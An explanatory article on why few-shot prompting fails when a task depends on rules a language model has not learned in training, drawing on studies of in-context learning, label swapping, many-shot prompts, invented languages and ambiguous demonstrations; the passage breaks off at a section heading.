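# Why few-shot learning can fail when a task depends on rules a model has not internalised

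## Few-shot prompting and the rules a task depends on

Few-shot prompting means giving a language model a small number of solved examples in its prompt, followed by a new case to solve. Each example, usually called a demonstration, shows an input with its correct output. The model's weights, the numerical values that training adjusts, do not change. The method often works well on tasks such as translating a phrase or judging whether a film review is favourable. It is less reliable when the correct output depends on a rule or body of knowledge that the model did not acquire in training, and researchers disagree about why.

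Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the model's weights to give high probability to the tokens that actually came next in an enormous collection of text. For GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI presented in 2020, the collection came to 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

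A prompt is the opening of a text, and the answer is its continuation. Somebody who wants a translation has to write an opening that a correct translation would naturally continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, compared three kinds of opening. A zero-shot prompt contains a description of the task in ordinary language and the new case, but no demonstrations. A one-shot prompt adds a single demonstration. A few-shot prompt adds several, usually between 10 and 100 in the paper's experiments, limited by how much text the model can take in at once. All three differ from fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by continuing its training on examples of one task, typically thousands.

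In symbols, let the demonstrations be the pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ) and let x be the new input. The model supplies

p(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x),

the probability of each possible answer y given all the text before it. On a task with a fixed set of answers, the experimenter takes the answer with the highest probability. Demonstrations can act only by changing what stands to the right of the bar. The function p is whatever training produced.

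Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, and the term has since widened. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) applies it wherever earlier text improves a model's later predictions without a change of weights, which includes following an instruction or matching a pronoun to its noun. Few-shot prompting is a narrow case, in which the model has to find the relation that the example pairs share and apply it to a new input. The researcher Sewon Min, quoted in The Gradient's article *In-Context Learning, In Context*, questions the word "learning". Min holds that if learning means gaining a new intrinsic ability, it requires updates to the weights, and that whatever happens when a model reads a prompt is a consequence of earlier learning.

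### What a demonstration can supply

A small invented language makes the problem easier to see. Suppose the prompt reads:

```
mip → mipa
sut → suto
lem → lema
dok → doko
gur →
```

The intended answer is *guro*, because *gur* has a *u*. Words with *i* or *e* take the ending *-a*, and words with *u* or *o* take *-o*. This is a latent rule, meaning an unstated rule that produces the correct output from the input in every example of a task. The four pairs in the prompt also fit a second rule, in which the endings alternate.

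Demonstrations like these carry several kinds of information at once, and a model can use some while missing others. The most obvious kind is the output format. Four lines of word, arrow, word make it likely that the fifth will also end in a single word. Format mattered when Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Without demonstrations, nothing indicated that the answer was exactly one word long, and GPT-3 scored 76.2%. With several fill-in-the-blank demonstrations it scored 86.4%, but with only one it scored 72.5%, lower than with none, so a model can need several examples to pick up even the format.

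Demonstrations also narrow the set of possible answers. Every output above is the input plus *-a* or *-o*, so the only candidates are *gura* and *guro*. Someone who noticed only this would be right about half the time. And the demonstrations show what kind of input to expect, here short made-up words with one vowel.

On ordinary classification and multiple-choice tasks, the demonstrations' input text, labels and format matter a good deal. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, measured their effects by changing them one at a time. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 percentage points in most of their set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points where the model predicted the label from the input. When they removed the paired format by listing only inputs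 or only labels, the models did about as badly as with no demonstrations, or worse.

Those tasks, including sentiment analysis, were of kinds that could have appeared many times in a model's training data. For such tasks, a demonstration can also identify a familiar task. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then leaves "goodbye" open. The prompt does not contain the French for "goodbye", but the pairs only need to show that the task is translation into French, and the model's weights provide the rest. In the invented language, the demonstrations have to supply a new rule. No training text contains the inflection of *gur*, so the model has to choose between *gura* and *guro* using the four pairs.

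Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this the difference between task recognition and task learning. A model performs task recognition when it identifies a known task from the prompt and applies what it learned before, and task learning when it learns a new mapping from the input-output pairs in the prompt. Formally, under pure task recognition, the model's answer would be the same if the prompt gave the inputs and outputs as two separate lists, without showing how they were paired. For example, a list of English words and a separate list of French words still suggest translation. But if the inputs are the words *mip*, *sut*, *lem* and *dok*, and the outputs are two endings in *-a* and two in *-o*, separate lists don't show which ending goes with which word.

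Task recognition and task learning also seem to be at least partly separate inside the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Disabling the recognition heads made task recognition collapse, while disabling the learning heads mainly reduced accuracy.

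### Internalised rules

A model has internalised a rule when training has put it into the weights, so that the model can apply it once it recognises the task. Any large recent model has internalised translation from English to French, but not the endings of the invented language. Min and colleagues warned that in-context learning may not work at all on a task if the model has not already captured how the task's inputs correspond to its outputs.

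Brown and colleagues described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the test cases look just like passages in the training text. Next is a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, followed by a particular style of a general task, such as question answering. At the far end, the model learns a new skill from scratch. They left open where GPT-3 stood on this spectrum, and thought its position might vary from task to task.

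Even the invented language's rule is probably not entirely new to the model. The words are new, but many real languages choose an ending by the vowel of the stem. The Turkish plural is *-ler* after *e*, *i*, *ö* and *ü* and *-lar* after the other vowels. A model that has learned a good deal of Turkish may need the four pairs only to work out which vowels go with which ending. That knowledge would help much less with a rule that assigned endings by the position of a word's first letter in a shuffled alphabet. So when a model fails, it is rarely safe to conclude that it had not learned the rule at all. It may have learned part of the rule, or learned it in a form that the prompt did not bring out.

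### GPT-3 and the Word-in-Context test

A well-known early failure of few-shot prompting came on the Word-in-Context test (WiC), in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With two possible answers, guessing gets about 50%. When Brown and colleagues gave 32 demonstrations to GPT-3, it scored 49.4% on the test set, although it did well on trivia questions in the same paper. BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model with roughly 340 million parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's, scored 69.6% after fine-tuning.

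GPT-3 scored about 55% on the development set, the data researchers use for trying things out. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that this small edge over chance did not hold on the test set and did not appear to come from scale. They also report that an even larger model of the same general design eventually beat chance.

The latent rule in WiC is hard to pin down. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *WiC is Not WSD* that the test never specifies how finely to divide a word's meanings. Their example is the word "club", used once for a sporting or social club and once for an administrative body. Under the human label, both uses have the same meaning, an organised group. A language model answered that the meanings differed, which is also defensible but does not match the label.

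Zhou and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They built new sentence pairs modelled on the original test because the models might have seen the original in training. Without a list of the word's possible meanings, and without first writing out an explanation, the models averaged 67.7% and the best scored 75.1%. That is well above GPT-3's score, though on different items. When the prompt listed the possible meanings, the average rose to 71.9% and the best score to 80.4%. On an easier set, built from words with widely separated meanings, the same addition raised the average from 74.9% to 81.0%. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a list of meanings also gives the model more information about the word, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with where the boundary lies.

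The pattern of errors is better evidence for their reading. On the easier set, where exactly half the pairs had the same meaning, the models answered "different" 69% of the time when they had no list and gave no explanation. Annotators also reviewed 140 sampled errors on the harder pairs. They agreed with the model in 76 cases and found that it had mistaken the word's meaning in only 19.

More recent models have similar difficulty with the related task of picking a word's meaning from a list. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 on a hard subset of items. Their accuracy was around 65% when the list made fine distinctions between meanings, and 87 to 89% on the same items when the distinctions were coarse.

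GPT-3 may have failed for a more basic reason, such as being unable to compare two uses of a word at all, and a score at chance is not enough to tell which explanation is right. But the BERT-Large result shows that the labels followed a pattern, and that a much smaller model could learn a fair part of it from examples when training updated its weights, whereas GPT-3 did not learn it from 32 examples in a prompt.

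Researchers have explained these failures in three ways. Some argue that demonstrations only help a model identify a task it already learned in training, so it cannot follow a rule it did not learn then. Others argue that demonstrations can teach a model a new rule, but that this fails when the model is too small, the demonstrations are too few or the rule is too hard. A third explanation is that the demonstrations give too little information to identify the rule, or that the model infers the rule but does not use it in its answer.

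## The view that examples can teach a model a new rule

Training may teach a model a general method for inferring rules, as well as particular rules. A few demonstrations could then teach it a rule that appears nowhere in its training text, because it could use the method stored in its weights to infer the rule from the prompt. The clearest evidence that a network can work this way comes from small networks trained without any text.

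### Learning a function from its examples

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, entirely on examples of linear functions. Each input x was a list of 20 random numbers, and the output was a weighted sum of them, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀. The coefficients w₁ to w₂₀ stayed the same within a prompt and changed from one prompt to the next. The prompts did not include them, so the network had to predict each output from its input and the input-output pairs that came before it.

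With two numbers instead of 20, a prompt might look like this:

```
(1, 2) → 8
(3, 1) → 9
(4, 1) →
```

The first pair implies that w₁ + 2w₂ = 8, and the second that 3w₁ + w₂ = 9. Only the coefficients (2, 3) satisfy both, so the answer is 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11. An average of the outputs in the prompt would lie between 8 and 9, so to reach 11 the network has to do something equivalent to solving the equations. If the prompt contained only the first pair, the coefficients (8, 0) and (0, 4) would both fit, giving 32 and 4 for the new input. Least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem, gives the smallest coefficients that fit, (1.6, 3.2), and so an answer of 9.6.

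Garg and colleagues tested the network on functions that were not in its training data. They scaled the error so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares reaches zero error once it has 20 pairs, one for each coefficient. The network's error was 0.02 at 20 pairs and 0.0006 at 40. With fewer than 20 pairs, its predictions were roughly the same as the best guess from least squares.

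Memorising sets of coefficients can't explain these results. The network saw about 32 million sets in training, and even the best match among them would have left an error of around 0.2. When the researchers used only 10,000 sets in training, the best match would have left an error of about 0.5, yet the network did almost as well as before. The same training method also worked for harder functions, including decision trees that reach their output through a sequence of four yes-or-no questions about the input. After 100 examples, the network's error on these trees was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for learning them.

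In each case, though, the network had trained on the same class of functions it was tested on, even if the particular function was new. What it learned could also be narrower than the class. When Garg and colleagues tripled the size of the input numbers, the error at 40 pairs rose from 0.0006 to 0.58, although the functions were still linear and least squares would have solved them exactly. They did not establish how far large language models do anything similar.

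### Evidence from language models

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 language models the same kind of problem as text, with 50 demonstrations and an instruction to reply with only the number. On linear functions of three inputs, only one of which mattered, Claude 3 Opus was off by 0.14 on average. Linear regression, which is designed for such functions, was off by 0.12, and GPT-4 by 2.26. Models trained on the internet have certainly read about linear functions, so the researchers also made up new functions, including a rising line with two waves added to it. On that function, eight of the ten best methods were language models, ahead of most of the standard statistical methods. The models struggled when the outputs came from a neural network with random weights, but they generally beat simple guesses such as the average.

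Ordinary language tasks need a different test, because a model may already know the answers. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the prompt, so that favourable film reviews were labelled "negative" and hostile ones "positive", but scored the answers by the true labels. A model that followed the demonstrations would score below chance (50%). With 16 demonstrations per label, accuracy for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, never fell clearly below chance. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but versions with additional training to follow instructions stayed at or above chance.

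In a second experiment, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so the labels no longer hinted at the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but scored well above chance at 540 billion.

A large model can already tell a favourable review from a hostile one, so when the labels are swapped or meaningless, the prompt only has to convey which label goes with which kind of review. These experiments show that large models use the pairing of inputs and labels, but they don't show a model acquiring a new distinction. Another test by Jerry Wei and colleagues comes closer to showing that. The models had to sort lists of 16 whole numbers into two groups according to a hidden linear rule. The largest model in OpenAI's Codex family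 learned something from the examples but was far from mastering the rule, beating chance by 19 percentage points. The smaller Codex models beat chance by 9 points at most.

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) built a task that could not have been in any training data. They had models identify who wrote each message in a private exchange between two of them. Every Llama 2 model tested did better than chance, and larger models were more accurate than smaller ones. The models may have learned in training how writing styles differ in general, but they had to learn these two people's styles from the prompt.

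Kossen and colleagues also swapped labels, and tracked the models' confidence as they added demonstrations. Large models learned to give the swapped labels more often than not, but their confidence levelled off at a lower level than with the normal labels, even when the prompt was as long as the model could take. An instruction explaining the swap helped only at first. With the neutral labels "A" and "B", the models learned either assignment equally easily, so the difficulty came from what they had learned in training. Kossen and colleagues reject both parts of Jerry Wei and colleagues' conclusion, because in their own tests small models did respond to swapped labels and large ones did not fully override their earlier learning.

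### Hundreds of demonstrations

If a model learns from demonstrations, more of them should help. Early models could read only a few thousand tokens at once, so this was hard to test. According to *AdapShot* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues made the first systematic study of many-shot prompting in 2024 and reported substantial gains from hundreds of demonstrations. Not all of those gains came from learning a rule. Lampinen and colleagues note that Agarwal's team also found that listing problems without their solutions could help a good deal, perhaps because the problems alone bring out a skill the model already has.

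*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on five tasks in which the model sorts short questions or requests into categories. It compared the original 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has room for roughly 150 to 200 demonstrations from these tasks, with a version that other researchers had trained further to read 80,000 tokens. The table gives each model's best accuracy with randomly chosen demonstrations.

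| Task | Categories | Original model | 80,000-token version | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% | 7.7 |
| TREC-fine (the same, finer) | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% | 15.8 |
| NLU (requests to an assistant) | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% | 10.6 |
| Banking-77 (bank customers' queries) | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% | 31.7 |
| Clinic-150 (requests in many fields) | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% | 28.4 |

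Some of the difference may come from the further training, but the long version also improved by 36.8 points on average as the prompt grew from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations.

The largest gains came on the tasks with the most categories, where a short prompt leaves most categories without an example. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the model mainly looks up demonstrations similar to the new case. On Banking-77, choosing a similar demonstration instead of a random one added 51.5 points when the prompt held only one, but the advantage shrank to 4.9 points with 1,500 demonstrations. Accuracy also hardly changed when the researchers stopped distant demonstrations from influencing one another inside the network and let only the new case draw on all of them. Looking up a similar case is a form of learning from the prompt, but it wouldn't solve the linear functions above, because no single pair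 reveals the coefficients.

The type of task affects how far many-shot prompting can go. *AdapShot* describes work by Zou and colleagues (2025) that distinguishes between tasks a model can solve using only similar examples and tasks that require all the examples together. Models could handle 64,000 tokens of demonstrations on the first kind, but some got worse at 16,000 on the second.

Later studies often find that accuracy peaks and then falls as examples are added. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), accuracy rose, levelled off and then dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, although a 14-billion-parameter model held up better than a 7-billion one. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that some prompts were so long that models did worse than with no examples. Bertsch and colleagues saw no significant drop on their five tasks, so the peak depends on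 the task and the model.

### Invented languages

A model can't have memorised the rules of an invented language, so invented languages seem ideal for testing whether examples can teach a new rule. But in the main studies from 2026, the prompt usually states the rule or supplies the vocabulary, which makes the task easier than inferring a rule from examples alone.

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts that both described a rule and showed examples. A prompt might define *-il* as "small", *-or* as "big", *-um* as "one" and *-nak* as "many", then show three of the four combinations on made-up words, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and ask for "big many wug". The correct answer is *wug-or-nak*, but a model that copies the most similar example will prefer *wug-or-um*. Six models strongly preferred the copy, eight strongly preferred the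 correct form, and three were in between. Model size did not determine which form a model preferred. Pythia-12B copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters, combined the endings correctly.

A model has to learn to combine the rules in a prompt, as Yang and colleagues found when they tested saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training. The model could recover each ending separately long before it could combine them. It picked the correct form from four options more often than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens of training, and could write the form unaided only after about 3.6 trillion. Extra training to suppress the parts of a smaller model that promoted copying did not produce the right answer, but training a model on documents that defined endings and then required them did.

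In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described, in ordinary English, fictional languages with features that are rare or absent in real ones, then checked whether the output shifted in the direction the description required. At least one of their models clearly followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. This shows that a model can apply an unfamiliar rule once somebody has stated it, but not whether it could have discovered the rule itself.

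In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested translation with 21 existing constructed languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon. They added dictionary entries to the prompt but did not describe the grammar or ask models to infer it. For Qwen3.5-9B, the entries raised translation scores on a 100-point scale by 9.8 points for languages with wholly invented vocabularies and by 5.1 points for languages that borrow their words from natural ones. A prompt can therefore supply some of the knowledge that a model did not get from training, and it helps more when the model knows less about the language.

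### Where failures come from

If demonstrations can teach a rule, a failure may mean that there were too few of them. No method can recover 20 unrelated coefficients from ten examples. The number needed depends on what the learner has already learned. Garg and colleagues trained another network on functions in which only three of the 20 coefficients were not zero, and after ten examples its error was just 0.09. Its training on this kind of function had made up for the missing examples.

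A model may also do too little computation before it answers. When a language model answers without first writing out its reasoning, the prompt passes through a fixed number of layers, 12 in Garg and colleagues' network, which limits the steps available for working out the rule. A rule that takes a long search to find might need more steps than this, even when the demonstrations are enough to identify it. If this is why a model fails, it should do better with the same demonstrations when it writes out its reasoning first.

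A model may also be too weak to learn a new rule from examples. Jerry Wei and colleagues' results suggest that size matters, and Garg and colleagues found that larger networks made smaller errors and could handle more coefficients. But Yang and colleagues' results show that training can matter more. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained very small models on simple operations, varying the number of demonstrations in each training prompt, and then tested them with demonstrations of a consistently wrong rule. Models that had trained with more demonstrations were more likely to follow the wrong rule on operations with bits and strings, but the number made no difference on arithmetic with remainders. Whether a model uses a rule in its prompt or one in its weights thus depends partly on what its training rewarded.

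These explanations are hard to refute, because anyone can respond to a failure by asking for more examples, more reasoning or a better model. Supporting them requires a case where one of those changes removes the failure. The swapped-label results are some evidence against the view, because the models' confidence levelled off as the number of demonstrations grew, though only within the short prompts those models could read.

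### A new rule, or one of a known family?

Someone who thinks that demonstrations only select a known task could reply to Garg and colleagues that their network learned one task, fitting linear functions, and used the prompt only to determine which function to fit. On this view, the network learned nothing new from the prompt. But if each linear function counts as a separate task, it learned a new one in every prompt. The two sides could agree on every result and disagree only about what counts as a single task.

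The reply is partly right, but there is a real difference underneath, which Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, managed to measure. They trained networks on linear functions with eight coefficients and slightly noisy outputs, and varied how many distinct functions appeared in training. They then compared each network with two ideal methods. One method considers only the functions from training, and averages their coefficients after weighting each set w by

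exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where the sum runs over the pairs in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise. Functions that fit the pairs badly get almost no weight. The other method, ridge regression, allows any coefficients at all and computes

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs from the prompt, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

In the two-number example, suppose training had contained only the coefficients (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Given the pairs (1, 2) → 8 and (3, 1) → 9, and the noise level that Raventós and colleagues used, the selecting method puts nearly all its weight on (2, 2) and predicts 10 for the input (4, 1). Ridge regression predicts almost exactly 11, which is correct, so the two methods give different answers however the tasks are counted.

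Networks trained on up to about 64 functions behaved like the selecting method and did badly on new functions. With more functions, they behaved more like ridge regression. The researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Further training on the same functions moved networks below the threshold towards the selecting method and networks above it towards ridge regression. Larger networks needed a greater variety of functions to cross the threshold, so a bigger model is not automatically better at learning new rules.

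Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two kinds of behaviour in three different settings. They described both as Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with probabilities for the possible rules and revises them as evidence comes in. A selector spreads its starting probability over the functions it has seen, and a general solver spreads it over the whole family, so in that sense the general solver is also selecting, from an infinite set. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that if the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can learn those tasks efficiently from demonstrations, and that it does so more by identifying a task than by learning it. Their result covers tasks in the mixture, and doesn't settle whether a model can compute an answer that no task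 from its training would have given.

Raventós and colleagues' networks and Garg and colleagues' networks could learn a new rule from examples, but only within a family of rules they had learned in training. This holds even for Garg and colleagues' most striking case of transfer, in which a network trained on the outputs of small neural networks then learned linear functions. Small neural networks of that kind can represent any linear function exactly, so the linear functions belonged to the family it had trained on. In practice, the two views therefore differ on the size of the families that a language model learns from text. The vowel rule that gives *guro* probably belongs to one of these families, but a rule based on a shuffled alphabet may not, and further demonstrations of it might only give the model more cases to copy.

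## The view that the examples convey too little, or that the model does not use what it infers

A model can fail at a task even though it has the rule, or could easily learn it. The demonstrations may suggest a different rule from the one their author intended, or the model may not use what it has inferred.

### Examples that fit more than one rule

The four outputs in the invented language, *mipa*, *suto*, *lema* and *doko*, fit a rule based on each word's vowel, but they also fit one based on its last letter, in which words ending in *p* or *m* take *-a* and all others take *-o*. Both rules turn *gur* into *guro*, so even a model that gives the right answer may be following the wrong rule. The rules give different results for *tup*, which becomes *tupo* under the vowel rule and *tupa* under the last-letter rule, and nothing in the four examples favours one answer over the other. Adding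 *tup → tupo* as a fifth example would settle the question, but adding *nim → nima* would not, because it fits both rules.

A few examples can fit many different rules. Suppose that each input has ten yes-or-no features, and that a rule answers "yes" only when certain features are present and certain others absent. Each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. Five examples can be labelled in only 2⁵ = 32 ways, and every rule produces one of these patterns, so at least one pattern must fit 1,846 rules or more. Fifteen examples can separate at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 rules, so it takes at least 16 to guarantee identifying the right one.

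Some examples narrow the choice much more than others. A single "yes" example leaves only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, because for each feature the rule must either require the example's value or ignore the feature. A single "no" example eliminates only the 1,024 rules that would accept it, leaving 58,025. Five "no" examples leave at least 53,929.

A learner still has to give an answer, and Bayes' rule shows what decides it. For two rules r and s and a set of demonstrations D,

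p(r | D) / p(s | D) = [p(r) / p(s)] × [p(D | r) / p(D | s)].

The first ratio on the right comes from the learner's prior, the probabilities it assigns to the rules before seeing any examples. If both rules fit every example equally well, the second ratio is 1 and the result depends only on the prior, however many such examples the learner sees.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured such priors in two GPT-3 models. One prompt contained favourable film reviews labelled 1 and unfavourable restaurant reviews labelled 0, so the label could stand for the opinion or the subject. Test reviews that combined these differently, such as favourable restaurant reviews, showed which rule the model followed. Both models were strongly biased towards labelling by opinion, and generally remained so when the alternative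 was the review's length or final punctuation mark.

On tasks with pairs of texts, the same demonstrations led the two models to different rules. The original model, davinci, tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions, relied on meaning.

These preferences were hard to override. When Si and colleagues wanted text-davinci-002 to follow the less obvious feature, it did so in 30.5% of test cases on average. Including examples that contradicted the obvious rule raised this to 51.6%, and adding an explanation to each example raised it to 64.3%. An ideal learner would drop a rule after a few clear counterexamples, but text-davinci-002 kept sorting reviews by opinion even when both instructions and examples pointed to a feature such as punctuation. Some failures that seem to come from ambiguous examples therefore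 occur because the model gives the evidence too little weight.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) introduced AmbiBench, a test in which every example fits several possible tasks. Fine-tuning on ambiguous examples made models much better at working out the intended task in new settings, while fine-tuning on unambiguous ones did not.

More recent models have trouble with ambiguous examples too. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, describe a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. The answer is Washington if the rule is "capital" and New York if it is "largest city". Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would rule out "capital". They tested the open model Qwen3-235B on a similar task, naming the sport that goes with a country. Accuracy fell from 26.5% with two demonstrations to 20.2%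 with eight when the examples fitted several rules, but rose from 42.1% to 60.2% over the same increase when they pointed clearly to one.

The two sets contained different examples, so the clearer set may also have resembled the test answers more closely. Tong and colleagues removed that doubt in a second experiment. Small transformers had to work out from number pairs whether the task was addition, subtraction or multiplication, always taking the remainder after division by 17. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 in all three cases, so it doesn't show which operation is being used. The transformers' error fell to 6% after eight demonstrations when every demonstration distinguished the three tasks. When only about one in four did, the error was still 45% after eight demonstrations and reached 5% only after 64.

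Ambiguity in the examples best explains errors on cases where plausible rules give different answers. It does not explain GPT-3's failure on the Word-in-Context test well. Any sensible way of dividing a word's meanings would separate a river bank from a savings bank, so a model that only divided meanings differently from the test should still have beaten chance.

### Rules that fill a manual

Some rules are too long for any small set of examples to convey, because they consist of many separate decisions that people made and wrote down. In the ACE 2005 event detection task, for example, the model must find words that report events and sort them into types, such as attacks or transfers of money. The instructions for the human annotators are 77 pages long.

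In *When does In-context Learning Fall Short and Why?*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 18 tasks of this kind. The tasks, which they call specification-heavy, typically take an ordinary person several hours to master. They gave six models a short instruction and, for most tasks, eight demonstrations. The table compares GPT-4, the strongest of the six overall, with the best earlier systems, nearly all of which were fine-tuned models with fewer than a billion parameters. The scores are F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both wrong and missed answers.

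| Task | GPT-4 with demonstrations | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| SST-5 (grading sentiment) | 58.0 | 59.8 |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding and classifying names) | 76.0 | 94.6 |
| ACE 2005 (detecting events) | 33.7 | 73.5 |
| TACRED (relations between people or things) | 25.2 | 76.8 |
| MAVEN-Subevent (events that are part of others) | 2.2 | 27.5 |

GPT-4 scored less than half as high as the earlier system on 10 of the 18 tasks. It came close to the earlier system's score on grading sentiment, where a short description covers most of what a person needs to know.

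Peng and colleagues then examined samples of GPT-4's mistakes and named three causes. The most common, at about 56% of errors, was a failure to read the passage closely. For example, GPT-4 put "John Deere 435" in the wrong category because it overlooked the word "tractor". In a follow-up, the researchers took 50 passages that GPT-4 had handled correctly and changed a few words so that the right answer changed. GPT-4 gave the same answer as before for 27 of them.

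About 29% of errors came from GPT-4 drawing the categories differently from the annotators. It regularly classed transfers of money as transactions, and the distinction between the two is explained in the manual but was not in the prompt. The third cause was difficulty with long texts. On DocRED, where the model looks for relations across a whole document, GPT-4's score fell from 35% to 5% as the passages grew from 20 to 200 words.

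Only the mismatched categories clearly show that the examples conveyed too little. GPT-4 didn't use the word "tractor", although it was in the passage.

If missing information were the main problem, fuller descriptions should help. Peng and colleagues tried them on 100 cases from each of five tasks and concluded that they didn't help. Four scores fell by no more than 1.4 points, which means little with so few cases. The only sizeable change was a gain from 31.2 to 36.9 on event detection, the task with the 77-page manual. So their result doesn't rule out that the manual would have helped if the models of 2023 had been able to make good use of such a long text. A 20-billion-parameter model did far better on nearly all of the tasks after fine-tuning, so the tasks were learnable. Current models can fit the whole manual in a prompt, but they may still misread it.

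### Inferring a structure without using it

To show that a model has inferred something and not used it, an experimenter needs a way of checking the inference separately from the answer. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, did this with words arranged on a grid. The model never sees the grid. A smaller version of their task might use this one:

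```
lamp    river   coin
bread   tower   glove
piano   cloud   spoon
```

The prompt begins with a random walk, a long list of words such as *lamp, river, tower, bread, piano, cloud*, in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. The experimenters placed the words at random, so their meanings don't help. The prompt then gives a few examples of a rule, such as *lamp → piano* and *river → cloud*, followed by a new case, *coin*. The rule is "two steps down", so the answer is *spoon*. The walk never goes straight from *coin* to *spoon*, so the model has to combine the layout with the rule.

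Lepori and colleagues used grids of 16 and 25 words, and also words arranged in a line. They first checked whether four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2-13B, had picked up the layout. For each word i they averaged its hidden states, the lists of numbers that a layer of the network computes for a token, to get a point hᵢ. One of their measures was

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

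where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the two words are neighbours on the grid and 0 if they are not. A low E means that neighbouring words lie close together inside the network. E generally fell as the walk got longer, so the hidden states came to resemble the grid. This confirmed an earlier finding by Park and colleagues (2025).

The models made surprisingly little use of this internal map. They reliably continued the walk when it formed the start of their own reply, but did poorly when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The map was about equally good in both cases.

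The models did even worse on the task with a rule, where they were usually given ten demonstrations. The best accuracy, on the 16-word grid, was around 40%. For one-step rules, that is not much better than the 33% a model would get by picking any word that appeared next to the new one in the walk. Walks of about 1,500 words did not help.

To find out whether the rule itself was the obstacle, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with an explicit list of each word's coordinates on the grid and kept the demonstrations the same. Accuracy rose substantially, to more than 75% for some models on the 16-word grid. These models could infer "two steps down" from examples, and in the original task they had a usable map in their hidden states, but they did not combine the two. The map was also fainter in the hidden states of the demonstrations than in those of the walk, as if the model had not carried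 it over to where it was needed.

Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, did better, but only on the easier layouts. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. Some had moderate success when the words formed a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. When the researchers described the grid to the two Gemini models, both solved the task almost perfectly. When asked to describe the layout behind a walk themselves, the Gemini models often recognised a grid of the right size, but the grader did not check whether they put each word in the right place. Nobody outside the companies can inspect these models' hidden states, so we cannot rule out that they failed to work out the map. The evidence that models form a map but do not use it comes from the open models.

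### Does the map do anything?

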